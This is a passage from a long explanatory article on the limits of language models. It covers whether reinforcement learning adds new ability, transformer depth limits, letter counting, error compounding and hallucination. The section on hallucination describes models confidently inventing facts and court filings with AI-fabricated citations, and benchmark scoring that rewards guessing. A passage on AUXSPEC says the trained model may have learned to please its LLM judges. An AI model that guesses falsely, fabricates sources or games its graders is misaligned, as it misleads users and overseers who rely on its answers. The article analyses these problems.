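The reliability gains don't seem to come from new reasoning either. On 28 problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model solved more often, a language model identified 26 steps that had made the difference. All 26 also appeared in the base model's attempts. In 17 cases, the base model had written the step in a failed attempt but hadn't carried it through.

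The work is careful but covers a particular kind of model. The starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, so they may already have had much of what training could add before reinforcement learning began. Eighteen of the 20 models have seven billion parameters or fewer. Physics made up at most about 1% of the stated training data for nearly all of them. Yang had also restricted the main physics set to problems that a different model, with 8 billion parameters, could sometimes solve, which limits how much new problem-solving ability that set could reveal.

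Reach also depends on which problems are counted. Yang counts a problem only if the base model finished all eight answers. If problems that the base model never got right but sometimes failed to finish were also included, reach for ProRL's second version would be 6.7 points, by far the highest of the models Yang recounted this way. The same model accounts for two of the five wins that held up, so very long training may do more than the averages suggest.

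### Problems that no attempt solves

Some problems defeat a model because of limits on what a network can compute in one pass, which no reward changes. Many others defeat reinforcement learning for a simpler reason: as in the earlier example with four answers, a group of answers that are all wrong teaches the model nothing. A group of G answers is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability

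1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight answers per group, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 7.7% for one it solves 1% of the time, and 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model already solves about half the time. This may also explain some of the losses that Yue and colleagues found. Updates on easier problems keep changing the shared weights, while rare solutions to hard problems seldom appear in a group and so get little reinforcement.

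Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to get round this by matching the training problems to the model's current ability. They give the model 256 attempts at every training problem and sort the problems by how soon a correct answer appears. A stronger model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the student model solves very rarely or never, and the student trains briefly on these solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, on a mix of problems hard enough to stretch the student but with enough solvable ones to produce a training signal. The whole cycle runs three times.

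The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged across five models and three maths benchmarks, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. After the curriculum, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, and no longer solved 38 that the base models had solved. Wu and colleagues saw roughly the reverse with ProRL.

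The result shows that post-training can move the boundary. It's weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions are a small amount of distillation, and neither comparison model received them. Some of the starting scores also look suspiciously low. A model that DeepSeek had distilled from a newer version of R1 solved only 17% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts, less than half as many as the older and plainer Qwen2.5-7B. A length limit may have cut off many of its answers, in which case some of the improvement would be what Yang calls finishing.

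Researchers can also change what the training rewards. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train directly for the best of several answers, so each answer earns credit according to how much it improves on the others in its group. A fifth correct answer to an easy problem earns nothing extra, while the only correct answer to a hard one earns a lot. Their method raised pass@256 by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another, compared with an earlier method of the same kind. But if answers are scored only as right or wrong, the model still learns nothing from a group with no correct answer.

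### A trained model that stays ahead

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case in which the starting model doesn't catch up with the trained one. The task is to turn a programming problem in ordinary English into a formal specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The specification must state exactly which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

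With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of 300 test problems and the reinforcement learning model solved 96.3%. The reinforcement learning model scored higher at every number of attempts tested, and its score with eight attempts beat the fine-tuned model's score with 256. With 256 attempts each, the reinforcement learning model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model didn't, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

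Giving partial credit probably helped. Each answer earned credit for how far it got through a series of checks, such as compiling and passing tests. In 37% of the groups, no answer passed every check, so a right-or-wrong reward would have taught the model nothing from them. With partial credit, the scores differed in 88% of those groups. The model also practised repairing its failed answers using the error messages, which gave it information that a score leaves out.

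The comparison model had already been fine-tuned but was still poor at the task, with a pass@1 of 18.7%. Its score was still rising at k = 256, so more attempts would have narrowed the gap further. Language models judged the answers in both training and testing, so the trained model may have partly learned to produce answers the judges favour. However, two of the study's own authors reviewed 100 accepted answers from the trained models and confirmed 90 of them. On a separate benchmark that doesn't rely on those judges, pass@1 rose from 57.3% to 91.9%.

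Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the length of the task. If a specification has 40 places to go wrong and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will produce a flawless answer about once in 7,500 attempts, so its pass@256 is only 3%. If training raises the rate at each place to 99%, two in three answers will be flawless. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, yet the improvement would count as a new ability in a test at k = 256. Yang's distinction between reliability and reach is therefore harder to apply to longer tasks.

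### What the proofs of 2026 add

During 2026, AI systems found proofs for several famous open problems in mathematics. The models couldn't have memorised those proofs, because they didn't exist during training. The results therefore rule out the most pessimistic reading of Yue and colleagues, that systems built on reward training can only rearrange solutions people have already written.

However, they don't show that reinforcement learning created the ability, because these systems also relied on a great deal of search and on proof checking. With a reliable checker, a system can make a million attempts and return only one that passes, so its success rate in practice is pass@1,000,000. If a model would write a proof once in ten million attempts, finding it with 95% confidence takes about 30 million attempts. If training raises the rate to once in ten thousand, about 30,000 attempts are enough.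 Training of the kind that Yang describes, which mainly makes existing steps more dependable, could therefore determine whether a search succeeds, even if the base model already assigned the finished proof some tiny probability. To separate the contributions, someone would have to give the base model the same search budget and checker.

In mathematics, failed attempts are also unusually harmless, because the checker discards the 9,999 bad ones. An agent that sends emails or moves money has no such checker for most of its actions, and its bad attempts take effect.

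## Tasks that the architecture makes hard

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning search for better settings of a network's weights. If no setting lets the network do a task, neither method will help, however good the data. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, and each position can use what the layer below computed at earlier positions. A longer input gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers. A task with many steps that each depend on the previous one may therefore need more layers than the network has.

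### Five balls and a long list of swaps

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that one pass through such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The circuits can get wider as the input grows, at a polynomial rate, but not deeper. Adding and counting are in TC⁰ because many gates can work in parallel and finish in a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far more precision than any practical model has.

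*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a puzzle about five balls to show what the limit excludes. The balls sit in five numbered places, and the instructions are to swap the balls in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball that began in place 1 ends in place 5. If the first two swaps change order, it ends in place 3. Each swap acts on the arrangement that all the earlier swaps produced, so a network can't add the swaps up as it could the flips of a light switch, where only the number of flips matters.

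Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that no TC⁰ circuits can solve the swap puzzle for lists of every length. This is equivalent to the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. If they are right, no choice of weights lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve the puzzle for every list in one pass. The same limit would apply to working out what a computer program does, or where the pieces stand after a chess game recorded only as each move's starting and finishing squares, because both tasks can encode the swap puzzle.

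The theorem applies to sufficiently long lists but doesn't specify how long they must be. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would need ten such rounds and a million would need twenty, so a model with dozens of layers might have enough depth for any list a user is likely to type.

Trained networks fall short much sooner. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a version of the puzzle in which each move is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Without writing out intermediate steps, a two-layer network could follow about 8 moves, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. The training data included the correct arrangement after every move, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain these limits.

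A different architecture can avoid the limit. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, so it takes more sequential steps on longer inputs. Merrill and colleagues found that a single recurrent layer learned to solve the puzzle. But it must process a text in order, while a transformer can process all of it in parallel, which makes training on enormous amounts of text practical. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. State-space models, a newer family that looks recurrent, share them. A small change to their design removes the limit, although in 2024 nobody knew whether the changed version would work well in a large language model.

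### Writing the steps down

The theorem covers a single pass, but a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes out the arrangement after every swap needs to do only one swap at a time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much writing out steps adds. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process that moves among a fixed set of states, including the swap puzzle. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof constructs suitable weights for a slightly idealised transformer but doesn't show that training will find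 them.

He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers that solved the puzzle perfectly for up to 128 moves when they wrote out every intermediate arrangement. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing randomly among the 60 arrangements (1.7%). Models also trained with reinforcement learning scored 71% to 80% with their written steps and no better than chance without them.

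Larger models trained on ordinary text did much worse. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was given the puzzle in words, with no limit on how much it could write. It got 62% right with four moves, 29% with eight, and never more than 7.5% with more than eight. Without written steps, no model in the test scored above 3%, even with four moves. The theorem can't explain this last result, because the models also failed on two comparison puzzles that one pass can solve in principle. Their weights were not suited to the task, and better training might have helped.

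Written reasoning helps current models with easier versions of these tasks. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested how many swaps of four objects a model could track, using 13 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Switching it on increased the number for 12 of the 13, and the median increase was 4.6-fold. The user or developer only has to change a setting, although reward training had already taught these models to write useful steps.

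### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

For years, chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation starts with tokenisation, which cuts text into pieces called tokens. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, most models use byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that builds a vocabulary of tokens according to how often they occur. Each token has a number, and the model receives only these numbers. If the tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three numbers that don't show how the word is spelled.

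That makes the task awkward but not impossible. A model could store in its weights that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, then add the counts, which is well within TC⁰. The harder part is learning the spelling of tens of thousands of tokens from text that rarely spells words out.

Newer models count characters more accurately. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), most of the eight models tested made errors on more than half of the words, and the best model made errors on 17%. In Uzan and Pinter's *CharBench* (2025), GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but gave the position of its last occurrence correctly only 63% of the time. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked open-weight models how many characters a string contains. Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 70%, 88% and 96%.

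In the same study, accuracy without written reasoning fell from 98% on English words that form a single token to 46% on words cut into six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%, though not every model ran in both modes. Words with many tokens also tend to be long, so length probably explains part of the fall. A fairer comparison uses random strings of the same length, which tokenisers cut into shorter pieces that hide fewer letters. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23. Tokenisation therefore affects accuracy, but often only slightly. In the older models that Uzan and Pinter tested, errors depended more on the word's length and how often the letter occurred than on the number of tokens.

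Developers have several ways to correct the problem:

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights | GPT-4o learned to count r's from examples | Other words or letters may need their own examples |
| Spelling built into each token's representation | The architecture | Letter counting improved by 14.8% in a small model | The model still couldn't reverse a word |
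| Spelling the word out first | How the model is run | Several models reach the right answer this way | The model can miscount a correct spelling |
| Calling a program | The software around the model | The count is exact | The model may not call it, or may pass it the wrong word |

The fine-tuning result comes from *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), which also points out that an ordinary program counts letters far more efficiently. In April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026) reports that users then found it failed on "cranberry". A few screenshots can't establish the cause, but a familiar risk of training on examples is that it corrects the famous case and misses similar ones.

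*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes the architectural remedy, which gives the model access to the letters in words. Both the modified model and the ordinary one still scored zero at reversing words, and usually wrote the word forwards. Access to the letters wasn't enough because reversal also requires handling them in order.

Spelling a word out usually gives each letter its own token, so the model no longer has to remember which letters "berry" contains. In an informal poll in Opper's *How many r's in Strawberry?*, eight of 11 models correctly answered three. Llama 4 Scout spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but still answered two. More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Larni and colleagues found that when the prompt included four examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes with 89% accuracy with reasoning on and 95% with it off.

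A program avoids both problems. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3 on every run. Larni and colleagues recommend using a program for their hardest tasks, such as extracting the text between two character positions in a long document, where the best model was right less than 7% of the time.

### Hundreds of identical items

Written steps help when each step has something to refer to. Dai and Fan took away that reference point by asking 205 models, without tools, to count a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas. Half of the models whose limit they could measure lost count by about 50 items, and the best reached 627. Claude Fable 5, a leading model, counted almost perfectly up to 317 and then failed abruptly.

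Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in the counting limit was zero. Dai and Fan suggest that writing a note such as "40 so far" while reasoning is useless if nothing marks which item was the fortieth. No known theorem rules out a transformer counting this far in one pass, so more training might raise the limit. However, the median counting limit grew only 1.6-fold between release years, while the amount of text that models can accept grew about 80-fold.

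A program can count any number of items, but its count can be wrong if the model gives it a faulty copy. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the row into a tool call, both made errors beyond a few hundred items. The program should therefore read the original text directly.

The counting test may matter for agents, which also have to keep track of a situation that changes with every step. Models that counted further tended to complete longer tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR, even after Dai and Fan controlled for general ability. However, they found this relationship by searching through 66 benchmarks, and it is based on 24 models.

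### Do small errors add up to certain failure?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against current language models concerns length rather than any particular task. It applies to autoregressive models, those that write one token at a time. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) declared such models "doomed". Let e be the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

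(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer is free of errors 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can produce at the same reliability. Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts in which LeCun concluded that training can reduce the error rate but can't eliminate the problem.

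The arithmetic is right, but the formula holds only if the error rate is the same from token to token and from answer to answer. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average. If one answer in ten contains ten errors and the rest contain none, the average is unchanged, but 90% of answers are flawless. Such clustering is plausible, since a model that misunderstands a question will get many tokens wrong and one that understands it may get none wrong. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on.

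Dependence between errors can be harmful. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each mistake left in the text makes later ones more likely, but does not fit it to data.

The more important assumption is that no error can be undone. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a page from Stanford, contrasts LeCun's formula with a model in which the text can return to a correct path. Suppose a text goes wrong with probability e at each token, and a text that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. In the long run, the chance of being on a correct path is

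r / (r + e)

With e at 0.1% and r at 1%, that is 91%, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million. In this example, the model takes about 100 tokens to correct an error.

A reliable checker makes recovery much easier. A task of 100 steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, succeeds only about once in 38,000 runs. If a checker catches every mistake and the model gets up to five independent tries at each step, the whole task succeeds 99.9% of the time. Programming tools often provide such checks. When code fails a test, the model can use the error message to try again.

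By 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If every error were final, a model would need a per-token error rate below about seven in a million to have at least a 50% chance of completing a 100,000-token task. Models succeed with lower accuracy than that because they find and fix many of their mistakes. Their success is strong evidence against using LeCun's formula to predict that long tasks must fail.

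The formula still applies where errors are final. If an agent makes 1,000 payments and sends each to the wrong account with an independent probability of 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of getting them all right. Another kind of system would have the same chance unless it made fewer errors or caught more of them. Abandoning token-by-token writing doesn't remove the limits of shallow computation either. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, face the same limit as a single pass if the number of rounds is fixed, as He, Fan and colleagues point out.

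### New architectures and hybrid systems

LeCun's wider case doesn't depend on the formula. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he accepted that language models are useful and hold a superhuman amount of textual knowledge. He argued that they don't understand physical reality, where predicting one discrete token after another works poorly. Brown replied that the models solve olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and he saw no sign that progress was levelling off. Success in mathematics and software does little to settle their disagreement about the physical world, because those fields consist largely of text and symbols.

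LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the exact tokens or pixels. He presented it as the better path, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. A planner built on such predictions would still accumulate errors over a long plan, so it too would need to check its predictions against what actually happens.

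Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on larger models, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls this the most promising way to join pattern recognition with robust reasoning. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that adding "bits of symbolic AI" can achieve much more than scaling alone. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which he calls "plainly neurosymbolic", although he thinks its symbolic code is a mess.

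The letter-counting program supports Marcus's proposal on a small scale, and so does the proof checker that discards a mathematical system's failed attempts. Claude Code is harder to interpret because its language model has also improved. Testing an older model in the same software, and the newer model without it, would show how much the model and the software each contribute. Marcus's proposal is also more compatible with further training than his criticism of scaling may suggest, since a model has to learn when to call a program and what input to give it.

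### Which limit calls for which remedy

Of these tasks, only the swap puzzle is limited by the transformer's architecture, and only for long lists answered in one pass. Letter counting depends on the weights, although the tokeniser makes the necessary knowledge harder to learn. The failure to count hundreds of identical items also appears to come from the current weights, since no theorem rules out better ones. Developers can try to fix both counting failures with more training, but they already have an easier remedy for exact work.

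How a model is run determines whether it can write intermediate steps, use a program or check its work. These methods can overcome limits that retraining can't, but they depend partly on the model using them unless software requires it. For example, a model with a calculator may still answer from memory. If software calculates every invoice total with the calculator and ignores the model's own figure, the total will be right as long as the invoice amounts are right.

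## False answers given with confidence

A language model can't calculate a stranger's birthday. It must have seen the date in training or be able to look it up. When it has done neither, it often gives a date anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination.

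*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to pre-training. Their result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it writes with a given probability appear about that often in the kind of text it learned from. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration because probabilities that match the text better reduce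 the loss.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often the next such statement would be about somebody new. If we pick one of the 100 million statements at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the others gives that person's birthday, and the method uses that 20% as its estimate.

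About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements are therefore about people whose birthdays were not in its training text. The model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements are false. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how much the text leaves out, but those facts aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

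In general form, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

where miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones. The corrections are not always small. One of them depends on how many false statements there are for each true one, and for birthdays the 2023 version subtracts 82 percentage points, which leaves nothing. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version subtracts about half a point and also allows for questions and for answers of "I don't know". With the numbers above, it implies that a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time, and that a suitable training method can keep the rate to about 20%.

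The argument doesn't cover facts that follow from rules, such as sums, or facts that appear repeatedly in the training text. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles are mentioned in many places, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent their titles. The same is probably true of court rulings, so the theorem doesn't explain the lawyers' fake cases, and better training might prevent them.

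In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple models trained on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and under the bound this can offset part of the increase. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, although the improvement was statistically significant in only six of eight configurations. By contrast, developers usually remove duplicates from their data.

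### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and reject it otherwise. If V is the number of true statements, then

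error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − miscalibration

The proof adds up the two kinds of sorting mistake. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the false statements. There are E/10 of these, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time. Now suppose it rejects 10% of the true statements, weighted by how often they occur. A calibrated model gives all the statements it rejects the same total probability they have in the text, which is 10%. The true ones have a total probability of at most V/E, because each has a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest of the 10% goes to false statements. The two 10% shares add up to twice the error rate in sorting, because true and false statements each make up half of the pile.

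When it is easy to judge whether an output is correct, as with spelling, the minimum error rate set by the bound is low. For a birthday the model has never seen, judging is little better than chance, so the bound implies that nearly every such birthday the model states will be false. The proof does not depend on transformers or on writing one token at a time, so the same limit applies to any system that learns to match the frequencies of its training text.

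### Why guessing survives further training

Post-training can escape the bound by making the model less calibrated, for example by teaching it to say "I don't know" more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a benchmark, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point it would not get by declining to answer.

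A reward with the same rule has the same effect. Suppose a model answers one question four times, giving one lucky correct guess, two wrong dates and one "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.25, and reinforcement learning pushes down "I don't know" as strongly as each wrong date. If a wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" still scores 0, the average is −0.25, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely.

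The team proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.)

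The choice of threshold also determines how many useful answers the model withholds. Imagine 100 questions. The model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, and an 80%, 60% and 10% chance on three groups of 20. If it knows these chances, the expected results are:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 68 | 32 |
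| 0.5 | 1 | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 40 | 38 | 2 |

The first step avoids 18 wrong answers and loses two right ones. The last step avoids four wrong answers and loses 16 right ones. A lawyer might still want the last step, but someone looking for gift ideas would not.

This assumes that the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be correct, and post-training can damage that ability. In a chart that Kalai and Vempala reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

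OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the older o4-mini ranks above the newer model. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model −4. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. It still answered too often, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to decline to answer.

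Reasoning ability alone doesn't seem to make models cautious. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that two earlier reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, and suggested that they might use reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined to answer.

At least one prominent leaderboard has since changed its scoring. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding hallucination on the same test. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. If it guesses on one of the questions it would have declined, a correct answer raises accuracy by one point, which adds 0.1 to the index.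 A wrong answer turns one of the 50 unknown questions into a hallucination, which lowers the hallucination score by two points. Because that score has half the weight, the index falls by 0.1. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can eliminate false answers. In their proof, they number every possible model and every possible question, starting from 0. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. In a variant of the proof, each model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

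The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models. It shows that every model would fail to match some possible set of correct answers, which is much weaker than showing that every model must fail on actual facts. Even in the variant, model number k can be right on the first k questions. If the list runs from short questions to long ones and k is large enough, those include every question a person could type in a lifetime. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, likewise argue that the theorem can't explain the failures people meet in practice.

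OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues had already conceded that a model doesn't hallucinate if it never answers, but their claim is about useful models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. They also note that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside sources.

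A developer can't work out from either argument how many questions a model can answer at a tolerable error rate. Someone has to measure that on current models.

### How far models have learned to decline

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the factual test used in the index. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model that declines all of those questions scores 0%, and one that always guesses scores 100%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives figures for an early version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, collected results for several models in June 2026, and Voss reports one result from November.

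| Model | Hallucination rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | arrowtsx.dev |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 88% | DeepLearning.AI |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | arrowtsx.dev |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | arrowtsx.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | arrowtsx.dev |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | arrowtsx.dev |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.2% | Voss |

These percentages are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly, so its 88% applies to the other 46%. It was wrong on about 40% of all questions and declined about 6%. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had not yet released, had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% correctly. If it answered exactly 45% correctly, it was wrong on 2.3% of all questions and declined nearly 53%.

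That is a very large change between two generations of one company's models. The later figure comes from a revised version of the test, and Google may have changed much more than how it rewarded the model. Still, the change is hard to reconcile with the view that confident invention is a fixed property of language models. The drawback is that a user who asks hard factual questions might get no answer to half of them.

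A low rate of false answers is also of little use if the model knows little. Artificial Analysis has listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate of all, at 1%. OpenAI's post had already described a similar case, in which a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge how reliable its answer is.

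### Teaching the missing facts

Fine-tuning a model on the facts it lacks, instead of training it to admit ignorance, can make it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. A plausible explanation is that such examples teach the model to state things that its earlier training doesn't support, and it then does the same for facts it hasn't been taught.

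Voss writes that fine-tuning on a specialised field, such as law or medicine, can lower hallucination rates. The two findings are compatible if the specialised examples mostly reinforce facts that were already in the model's training data. In that case, fine-tuning is a reasonable way to make partly learned knowledge reliable, but using it to add new knowledge is risky.

### Looking the answer up

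Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Software searches a collection of documents or the web, places the passages it finds in the model's input, and prompts the model to answer from them. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports using retrieval even if the documents come entirely from the training data, because the model no longer has to remember them.

In an opinion piece for the Taiwanese site Yam News, Chang Kung-ming (2026) writes that retrieval reduces hallucination by 30% to 70%. He also cites a February 2026 study in which the best model hallucinated 30.2% of the time on average, even with web search on. He gives few details of the tests, so these figures are only a rough guide.

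Models can still make errors when given the right document. Voss quotes July 2026 results in which GPT 5.4 made unsupported claims in 7% of cases when summarising a supplied text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.3%. Links to sources don't guarantee accuracy either. In an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage, the three lowest-ranked platforms got their citations wrong more often than their answers.

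Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and a model trained on right-or-wrong scores will then guess from memory. Software could block any answer that lacks a supporting passage. That would prevent most such guesses, but users would also lose every correct answer that the documents don't cover.

### Asking again, or asking another model

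Answers are much easier to check when the model is given a source, because a second system can compare each sentence with the text. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors that can be checked this way to survive, since a filter could remove them. Existing filters still make many mistakes. Chang describes one that rates each sentence of a summary with a precision of 0.85 and an F1 score of 0.80, so it misses about a quarter of the bad sentences, and 15% of the sentences it flags are fine.

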